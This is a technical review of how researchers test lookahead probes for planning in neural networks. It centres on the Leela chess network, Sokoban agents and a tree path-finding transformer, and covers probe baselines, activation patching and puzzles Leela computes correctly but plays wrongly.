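# Testing lookahead probes on networks known to plan: chess, Sokoban and graph path-finding

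## What a lookahead probe measures and why it needs known cases

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Many networks produce one step at a time. A language model writes text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a game-playing network picks a single move from the current position. It is hard to tell from the output whether such a network works out later steps before it takes the current one, because the output contains only the steps it took. Researchers therefore examine the activations, most often with a probe, which is a small, usually linear model trained to predict some property from them. A lookahead probe predicts a future move, state or token.

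Lookahead probes can often recover later moves or tokens from a network's activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) decoded the move two turns ahead from the chess network Leela with 92% accuracy. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) recovered tokens beyond the next one from a single activation vector of the language model GPT-J-6B, with a best accuracy above 48%.

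A high score on a lookahead probe has at least three possible explanations. The network may have planned. The future may have been predictable from the input, so that a probe could recover it from any faithful record of that input. Or the network may have computed something for the present step that happens to correlate with a later one. Refining the probe will not distinguish these explanations, so it is more useful to try the same probe on networks that researchers already understand by other means.

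### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer, and b is a vector of constants. Each row of W gives its answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone.

Probes can be very small. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. For each square, the probe used 32 activations to predict whether the next box to leave that square would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would ever leave it. With five possible answers, that takes 160 weights. A probe this small can compute weighted sums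 but cannot solve a Sokoban level, so when it answers correctly, the agent's network must have already done most of the computation, though the correct answer doesn't show what kind of computation that was.

### Futures that need no plan

In one chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as an illustration, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Suppose a probe correctly reads Black's capture from the activations of a network that is choosing White's first move. This would show very little about whether the network looks ahead, because the capture can be predicted from the knight move alone. The network might have chosen that move for some other reason, perhaps because the position resembled others from its training. The rook move is a better target because White has alternatives at that point.

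In text, one token often largely determines the next. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City", and anything that predicts "New" can easily predict "York" as well. Pal and colleagues measured this effect with a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. It predicted the token after the next with 20.1% accuracy. Their best method more than doubled that figure, so pairs of adjacent tokens do not explain the whole result, but longer fixed phrases could explain some of the rest.

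*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a purer case, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy calculation in which probe error is a poor guide to information. In discrete form, a state X takes one of ten equally likely non-zero values. One target is always 0, so the probe predicts it without error, although X carries no information about it. Another target equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. The probe does badly on this target, although X carries 1.66 bits about it. Ranking the two targets by probe error therefore reverses their ranking by information.

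A probe can decode the future because the input makes it likely, even if the network has not planned it. This is the predictability confound, and better probe design cannot remove it entirely. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains all the activations that follow, so no hidden state contains information beyond what the input implied. The sensible question is how the network organises and uses that information.

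*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the remaining explanation "breadcrumbs": the features that best serve the present prediction are also the ones that later predictions need. The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the network computes features that are useless now because they will be useful later. Pre-caching is real preparation, but it does not meet the definition of lookahead below, since the stored result need not affect the present choice.

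### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier work on language models looked for evidence of a goal and called it planning. Stricter vocabulary comes from the Sokoban literature. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, which on its own demands little. Their more useful notion is the causally represented plan. Let z be the network's state now, s a hypothetical later state of the game, a the action the agent will take there, and m a simple model such as a linear probe. The network causally represents its plan if two things hold:

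- **Prediction:** m(z, s) matches a with sufficient accuracy, on average over later steps.
- **Causality:** when a researcher edits z so that m reads out a different plan, the agent's later actions change to match.

A network looks ahead when it computes something about a later step and uses it to choose the present one, and a single line of play is enough. Search requires more, because the network must generate several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

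Bush and colleagues use a different definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent that recognised a level, recalled a memorised solution and followed it would have a represented plan that influenced its actions, but it would not meet the second condition because it would not have evaluated that plan. Two groups can therefore agree on every measurement of the same kind of agent and still disagree about whether it plans.

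Work on language models has added the condition that a plan must also affect the steps before its target. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An improviser writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme, "rabbit" or "habit", only at the last position. A planner picks the rhyme first and writes towards it. Their criteria for planning require an internal feature that encodes the future word. Suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change something on the way to the future word, and remove that word from the output. Hanna and Ameisen have a similar requirement, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation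 may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" regardless, so the representation did not affect the wording that led to "Austin".

### Baselines for the probe

A control baseline is the score a probe would get if the thing it is supposed to detect were absent. Different baselines rule out different alternative explanations for the probe's score, and papers do not always specify which baseline they use.

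The oldest worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still defines it this way. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorised nearly everything.

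Another check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did this for Leela and got 15% accuracy. That result also shows that the probe isn't computing the answer itself, but it doesn't test whether the probe succeeds because the moves are predictable, since a random network has not learned which moves are likely.

A probe may score well because the output is predictable, so it should be compared with a baseline given only the input or the statistics of the output. Bush and colleagues used probes trained on the raw Sokoban board. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed language models for the rhyme word of an unfinished couplet. They checked their probes on ordinary text against a model that used only token frequencies. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) directly measured what a representation contains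 beyond the baseline, instead of comparing two scores.

A probe can pass even these controls without detecting planning. A linear probe on a raw chessboard would probably fail to find Black's forced capture, because finding it requires knowing the rules of chess. A probe on Leela's activations might well succeed, because Leela has learned a good deal about which moves are possible. The probe on the trained network would then do better than the raw-input, random-network and random-label controls, even though the move needed no planning.

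### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but networks contain a lot of information they never use. To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in an important detail, such as a puzzle and the same puzzle with one piece moved. They save the activations from one run, copy a chosen part of them into the other, and let the computation continue. If copying from the altered puzzle into the original makes the answer wrong, the replaced part held something the network needed. Researchers can also copy in the other direction to test whether a part is enough to restore the answer.

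The size of the effect often comes in log odds. For a probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Jenner and colleagues report one patch that lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. Starting from 50%, the odds fall from 1 to e^(−1.88), about 0.15, and the probability falls to 13%. Starting from 90%, the same drop leaves 58%, and starting from 99% it leaves 94%. The scale treats all these as equal effects, although only the fall from 50% to 13% would be likely to alter the network's choice of move. At 58% or 94% the best move still outweighs all the others together.

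Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) zeroed the information that selected parts of a Sokoban network's memory had carried over from earlier steps. The network then recomputed those parts from the latest observation alone, which keeps the activations closer to those in training than setting the parts themselves to zero would. A large loss of performance is more informative than a small one, because other pathways in the network may compensate for the missing part.

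Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the network towards a chosen representation. A trained probe supplies a natural candidate, namely the row of weights for the desired answer. Bush and colleagues simply added that row. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here p is the probe's weight vector. If the score h·p is already at least α, h stays the same. Otherwise, steering raises the score to exactly α. Steering needs its own control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can change behaviour. When Bush and colleagues steered with random vectors of similar length, the agent took the intended detour in about 30% of trials in one set of levels.

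A probe can decode information at a position where intervening has little effect. Ma and Rui found that the coming rhyme was strongly decodable at the line break in several large language models, but patching that position had almost no effect except in one model. Even when the decoded information has a causal effect, the network may not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes chess positions in which the right continuation is decodable and causally important inside Leela, but Leela plays a different move.

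### Two kinds of ground truth

Checking a lookahead probe requires cases where the answer is known without it. There are two kinds of answer. Task ground truth is the correct future, such as the winning line or the only path, known independently of the network. Researchers can use it to check whether the probe's reading is right. Mechanism ground truth is the algorithm inside the network, worked out from its weights and activations. With it, they can check whether the reading corresponds to anything the network computes on the way to its output. A probe can pass the first check and fail the second, as with the forced capture.

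For Leela, the ground truth is mostly about the task. Each puzzle has a known best line, and Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles Leela solves, because a network that misses the best line can't be expected to represent it. They identified some of the parts of the network involved but say they don't know the exact algorithm.

Researchers understand much of the Sokoban agent's mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues traced in the weights how it builds and prunes its routes, although they could not interpret 21 of its 96 memory channels. The task determines the probe's target less strictly, because a level can have many solutions and the target is whatever the agent goes on to do.

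*Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a complete explanation of how a network plans. It studies a small transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) trained to find paths in trees. Any two points in a tree have exactly one path between them, so there is only one correct sequence of future steps. The network finds the path by working backwards from the goal, one level of the tree per layer. This explains nearly all of its performance on paths short enough for its number of layers, but the explanation is less complete for longer paths.

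### Why negatives matter as much as positives

Something like planning occurs in the chess, Sokoban and path-finding networks. A probe's success on them shows that it can detect a plan, but not whether it also gives a positive result when there is no plan.

In the standard cautionary example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions shown in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for neural networks, in which a probe on a language model with random weights classified the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy.

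Suppose a probe gives a positive reading on 95 of 100 networks that plan and on 90 of 100 that do not. If a new network seemed equally likely to be either, a positive reading would raise the probability that it plans from 50% to 51%. If only 10 of the 100 non-planners tested positive, the same reading would raise it to 90%. The probe detects planners equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it gives a positive reading on non-planners.

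The negative controls also have to be hard enough. A random network is an easy one because it cannot do the task at all. The ordinary text that Ma and Rui used as a negative control is easy for a different reason. Their probes did no better than token frequencies at predicting eight tokens ahead, but text that far ahead is difficult to predict by any method, so the confound could not have appeared. A hard negative control is a trained, competent network that has no plan but whose future behavior is predictable.

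Interventions need known cases too. Suppose the network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 works by adding two to a stored number. A probe on that number can forecast the whole sequence. If we change the stored number from 4 to 10, both the forecast and the output become 12, 14, 16. The network passes both the prediction test and the causality test, even though it only adds two each time.

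## Future moves decoded from the Leela chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search, which uses those proposals to explore possible continuations. The tree search looks ahead by design, so Jenner and colleagues left it out and studied the network alone. The network processes a position in one pass through its layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller version playing without search on the website Lichess has reached a rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

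The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. Its training targets therefore came from looking ahead, but it could have learned to match them without looking ahead itself, for example by using a very large collection of rules of thumb.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. It has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one per token. Each square has its own vector of 768 activations, which the layers update in turn. Information can flow in both directions between any two squares, while in most language models it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The network's output stage scores a move using only the vectors for the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square it lands on (the target). This led the researchers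 to guess that Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Choosing the puzzles

In this work a "move" is one player's turn, so the player to move makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. They filtered these with Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in if it met three conditions:

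- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained after filtering. The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second ensures there is a known line to look for in Leela's activations. Jenner explained the third to Filan (2024) in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, saying that if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, so there would be no single future move to find.

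### Choosing the corrupted boards

If the two boards used for activation patching differ too much, almost every part of the network will seem to matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore used Little Demon 2 to find small changes that ruin the best move for a reason that is hard to spot.

For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a board only if the change cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but lowered the log odds from a weaker network, Little Demon 2, by no more than 0.2. They also dropped boards that made the player's position clearly better, since these often offer a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. Of the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. Patching between the original and altered boards shows which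 parts of Leela respond to something that the weaker network does not detect.

In the earlier puzzle, where a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares mate by a rook moving from d4 to h4, the corrupted board differs from the original at h6. That square lies between h4 and Black's king on h8, so any piece there blocks the rook's check. The knight move then just loses a knight, but one has to look ahead to the rook move to see why.

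### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, h6 matters most in the early layers because the two inputs differ only there. g6 matters most in the late layers because the output stage reads the knight move from that square. h4 matters most in the middle layers, although nothing will happen there until White's next turn.

The same pattern appears across the whole dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. Those maxima average 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because the 61 squares will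 usually include some that matter tactically for other reasons, and the most influential square is chosen in each puzzle.

The effect varies a lot from puzzle to puzzle, which the averages don't show. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at a number of these and found explanations for them, but Jenner conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. In the other puzzles the effect is often large, with a move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

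### One attention weight and the piece-movement heads

In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between positions, which in Leela are the squares of the board. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information it copies from one to the other. The board has 64 squares, so each head computes 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in total.

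When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the knight puzzle is from h4 to g6. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time".

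They then set this one weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. This is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights. It also fits the patching results, where the important square is the third move's target up to about layer 11 and the first move's target after layer 12. But in most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can be at most one of several routes by which such information reaches the first move.

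Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. By looking at attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, Leela might use the rook heads to compute what a rook on the new square would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked everything that the heads for the relevant piece carry out of the third move's target, except what goes to the square the piece came from. In the knight puzzle this would mean cutting h4 off from every square but d4 in all the rook heads, so that the check on the king went unregistered. (The puzzle is only an illustration here, because the experiment used lines longer than three moves.)

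This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The random square is a weak control because the third move's target is nearly always in a contested part of the board, and piece-movement heads presumably also help to compute facts about the current position, such as which squares a rook already attacks. A better control would be a square that matters just as much in the current position but plays no part in the future line.

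All these measurements use the probability of the correct move. The researchers repeated them with Leela's estimate of its winning chances and got similar results, which they expected because both outputs use the same 15 layers.

### The bilinear probe

The probe copies the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. It takes the first move's target square t₁, which Leela's own output supplies, and scores each square y as a candidate for the third move's target t₃:

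P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the activation vectors of the two squares after a given layer, and c is a learned constant. The learned 32 × 768 matrices U and V compress the two vectors to 32 numbers each, and the score is the dot product of the compressed vectors plus c. The probe is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, takes the predicted target and scores every square as the third move's source. In the knight puzzle, the first probe should choose h4 given g6, and the second should choose d4 given h4.

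Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, accuracy reaches 15%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a peak of 90% in a repeat of the experiment on 23,601 solved puzzles.

U and V together contain 49,152 weights, far more than the Sokoban probe's 160. The probe also multiplies activations from two squares instead of just adding them. This extra capacity isn't enough by itself to decode future moves, since the probe reaches only 15% accuracy on the random network.

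The patching and attention experiments did not use the probe. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but so do random changes. The team also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. So by the definition of a causally represented plan that Taufeeque and colleagues use for Sokoban, Leela passes the prediction test but has not passed the causality test. The causal evidence concerns the square where the probe finds the third move, and it is still an assumption that Leela uses the same information the probe reads there. Jenner said in the same interview that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the output, though it takes more argument to connect them to look-ahead.

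### What the filter does to the result

The 92% applies to puzzles that Leela solves, that a weak network fails, and that have a forced reply and one winning continuation. Some selection is unavoidable, because scoring the probe requires a single correct line. But it means that the experiments show look-ahead in some positions and provide little evidence of how often Leela relies on it. In a LessWrong comment on the work, Jenner said that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions. Requiring Leela to solve the puzzles also excludes those it appears to solve internally before playing a different move.

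The researchers added the filter partly in response to early results. According to the post, their first experiments, on unfiltered puzzles, gave noisy and often small effects, and the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles a weaker network could solve. According to the paper, they chose the filter's thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results. Filtering is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it makes the average effect sizes a poor guide to tactical puzzles in general, let alone to chess.

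The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues found that nearly all their effects were weaker in the other 17%. For L12H12 the result reversed, and zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The evidence that this head carries information back from the third move therefore comes mainly from puzzles with sacrifices.

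### Is a random network a strong enough baseline?

Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe's 15% accuracy on a network with random weights is well above chance. Such a network still preserves much of the information about where the pieces stand, and the third moves of tactical puzzles probably cluster in predictable places, such as near the enemy king. The gap between 15% and 92% comes from what Leela has learned, which may include look-ahead but also general chess knowledge that makes the third move easy to guess.

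According to the paper, the puzzle filter required Little Demon 2, a weak network, to give a low probability to every move the player makes in the line, including the third, which it evaluated with the first two already played. If that is right, a simple network would not have picked the third move even with that position on the board, so crude heuristics cannot explain the 92%. But *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), which reused the same dataset, describes a filter in which the weak network had to give less than 5% to the first move and more than 70% to the reply, with no condition on the third move. If Cruz's description is accurate, many of the third moves could be obvious, and the filter would not rule out crude heuristics.

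The paper compares Leela only with the random network. A stronger baseline would be a probe on a trained network that fails these puzzles, such as Little Demon 2. If that probe could also decode the third move, the move would be predictable without Leela's greater tactical ability.

Cruz's results come close to a natural test of the confound. In puzzles where every move lands on a different square, Cruz's probes find the second move, which is the opponent's reply, with high accuracy. Yet patching that square has no significant direct effect on Leela's choice, and the same is true of the fourth move. The opponent's replies in this dataset are predictable by design. Leela may still use these moves in a less direct way that patching misses. Patching gives different results for the second move and the player's third move, a difference that the probe's accuracy would not have revealed.

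### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each digit of a label stands for one move, and moves with the same digit share a target square. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. Patching the attention heads gave quite different results for the four kinds of three-move puzzle:

| Pattern | What happens | Heads that matter when patched |
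|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | L12H12, with an average drop of 0.73 log odds |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player lands where the opponent has just moved | None strongly |
| 123 | Three different squares | None strongly |

L12H12 also contributes more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, contributes more in longer lines that don't.

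Cruz also found that in five-move puzzles the fifth move's target affects the choice of the first move, to a degree that depends on the pattern. The effect is strong in 11223, where the opponent twice takes the piece that has just moved, moderate in 11234, and barely visible in 11233. Cruz proposes that the effect depends on the relation between three consecutive moves, whichever turn they begin on. Under this rule, effects are strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then goes elsewhere, and weakest when the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The rule fits the patching results for the third and fifth moves well, but those for the seventh only loosely. Cruz also lists two patterns, 12334 and 12344, in which L12H12 does not behave as the rule predicts.

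The evidence is weak for the claim in Cruz's abstract that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. There were only 2,200 seven-move puzzles, so Cruz loosened the filter, letting the weak network give the first move up to 20% probability and no longer requiring a forced reply. On these puzzles, a probe for the seventh move does only slightly better than one on a random network, and patching that move's target square has a small effect. The evidence for the fifth move is much stronger, at least for some patterns.

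### Two lines at once

All the experiments so far follow a single line of play, which is enough to show look-ahead but not search. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles with two good first moves. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and the continuation of each line at least 70%. The lines could not include checkmate and had to use different target squares. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

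Patching the third move's target in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Part of this increase is arithmetic. Probabilities add up to one, so weakening one of two evenly matched moves automatically raises the other, whether or not the network compares them. The increase is also what one would expect from a player who finds a flaw in one plan and turns to another. The experiment suggests that Leela can carry two lines in the same pass, each supporting its own first move. Cruz found that L12H12 handled the two lines separately, with little exchange between them. These results don't show that Leela evaluates where each line leads and chooses the better outcome, as search requires. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each pattern plotted.

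Jenner described a more telling test to Filan, though it was informal and unpublished. The team measured Leela's estimate of its winning chances in a few positions where two different first moves lead to mate. The estimate stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. The estimate behaved like a maximum over two options, staying high as long as either mate worked, and the arithmetic of move probabilities can't produce that. The team did not find a rigorous way to run the test across many puzzles.

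### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

When Jenner and colleagues presented their results on LessWrong, a commenter argued that none of the methods could distinguish look-ahead from what the commenter called multi-move pattern recognition. In the knight puzzle, for example, a network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8 and can't escape to g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. This network would need information about h4 to choose the knight move, so damaging that square would hurt it just as it hurts Leela. But it would only be matching the current position against a detailed template, and it would fail on combinations that its training hadn't covered.

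Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any king in a corner, or for any pawn that cannot safely capture, up to a fully general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which work across a broad range of positions.

Cruz's results can support either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz acknowledges that the study cannot determine which explains the behaviour. The same three-move relations seem to matter at different points in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But that mechanism works for some arrangements of captures and hardly at all for others, and a general procedure for following a line of play should depend less on the arrangement.

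By the definition of look-ahead given earlier, a sufficiently flexible template that represents the rook's arrival on h4 would qualify. The commenter had a stricter definition in mind, the ability to work through a combination unlike any in training. To test for it, the commenter proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with one tactical theme removed from the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still find the moves, follow them to the end and recognise the mate, whereas a pattern matcher should miss it because it would have no template connecting that theme with mate. Jenner expected a network to pass if the theme was very narrow. He was much less sure about a broad theme such as all back-rank mates, but thought a pass was still plausible if both predictions came from very simple output stages on top of a shared network.

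## When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, posted August 2025, revised November 2026) repeats the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though the winning move has the highest probability partway through the network. By the output, another move has a higher probability.

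### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. To see what it would play if it stopped earlier, the researchers adapted the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. They take the activations after a given layer, leave out everything the remaining layers would add, and pass the result to the network's usual output stage. This gives a probability for every legal move at every layer.

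The method needs one adjustment for Leela. Each of Leela's layers has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Leela rescales its activations after every step, and its output stage was trained on activations that had gone through all the rescalings. The researchers therefore set the outputs of the later steps to zero but kept the rescaling. The method trains nothing new. A common variant trains a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and that output.

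As a check, the researchers had the layers play a tournament against each other. With the 15 layers numbered 0 to 14, the rating was 609 after layer 0, 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. So the readings from the middle layers are meaningful, but they produce weak play.

### A mate in two

In one of the paper's puzzles, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The probabilities of four queen moves change through the network as follows:

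| Queen move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Takes on h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Retreats to d7 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move is already the most likely after layer 0, which is too early for the network to have computed a mate. The early layers favour captures in general, and the next three most likely moves at that point are all losing queen captures. Layer 12 distinguishes between captures, raising the winning one's probability to 88.3% and nearly eliminating the losing one on h2. This layer contains L12H12, the head that carries information back from the third move.

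When the researchers zeroed that one attention weight, the probability of the winning move in the output fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still raising the move's probability in the output, but even 5.8% is too low for Leela to play it. Leela plays the retreat to c8 instead, which the conventional chess engine Stockfish rates as almost five pawns worse for Black than an equal position.

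### What counts as a forgotten puzzle

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They took the same Lichess puzzles as the earlier work and filtered them the same way. They describe the filter as Cruz does, with no condition on the third move, so the worry that a weak network might find that move applies here too. They also required Leela to give a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles to compare with 23,601 that Leela solves.

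Forgotten puzzles are less common without the filter. The paper's figures imply about 450 in a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

The definition of a forgotten puzzle is broad, because the right move can appear at any of fourteen intermediate layers. The early layers favor captures and checks, and in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A layer could often pick the right move without any look-ahead, so the evidence for look-ahead has to come from the other tests.

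### The look-ahead tests give nearly the same results

Activation patching shows the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square hurt the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. Of the 5,597 usable forgotten puzzles, 85.9% met this criterion. As before, a random square is a fairly weak control.

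Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

The researchers also tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, using the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the one weight displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, against 9.8% when they cut all the others. Cutting a second weight, in head L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. The test does not establish how many of the remaining puzzles the middle layers solved by look-ahead and how many by favouring forcing moves.

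The probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. It starts from the first move's target square. On forgotten puzzles Leela's output gives the wrong move, so the researchers supplied the right square. The 79% therefore measures how well the probe can continue the winning line when it is given the correct target square for the first move.

### A correct reading that mispredicts the move

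The probe and the interventions can thus correctly identify what Leela has computed but not what it will play. By a rough calculation, Leela plays the correct move in 73% of the puzzles in the two datasets combined, and in 76% of those where the probe finds the right third move, using the probe's peak accuracy on each dataset. Within this pool, a correct reading is therefore very weak evidence that Leela will play the winning move. The pool leaves out puzzles that no layer solved, so these percentages do not apply to chess puzzles in general.

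By definition, a probe for a causally represented plan must match the action the network will take. On forgotten puzzles, the probe matches the best line instead. The original dataset could not reveal this difference because Leela solved every puzzle in it, so the best line was always the one it began to play. If a probe is tested only on a network's successes, its accuracy can't show whether it is reading what the network has worked out or what the network will do.

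The interventions have a similar weakness. In the mate in two, the drop from 5.8% to 1.0% is 1.79 in log odds, about as large as the average patching effect that Jenner's team reported for the third move's square. An effect that large makes the look-ahead mechanism look important, even though it does not decide the move here.

### Does Leela's other output know better?

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. These estimates come from playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they don't show that one part of the network already had the answer and another part failed to use it.

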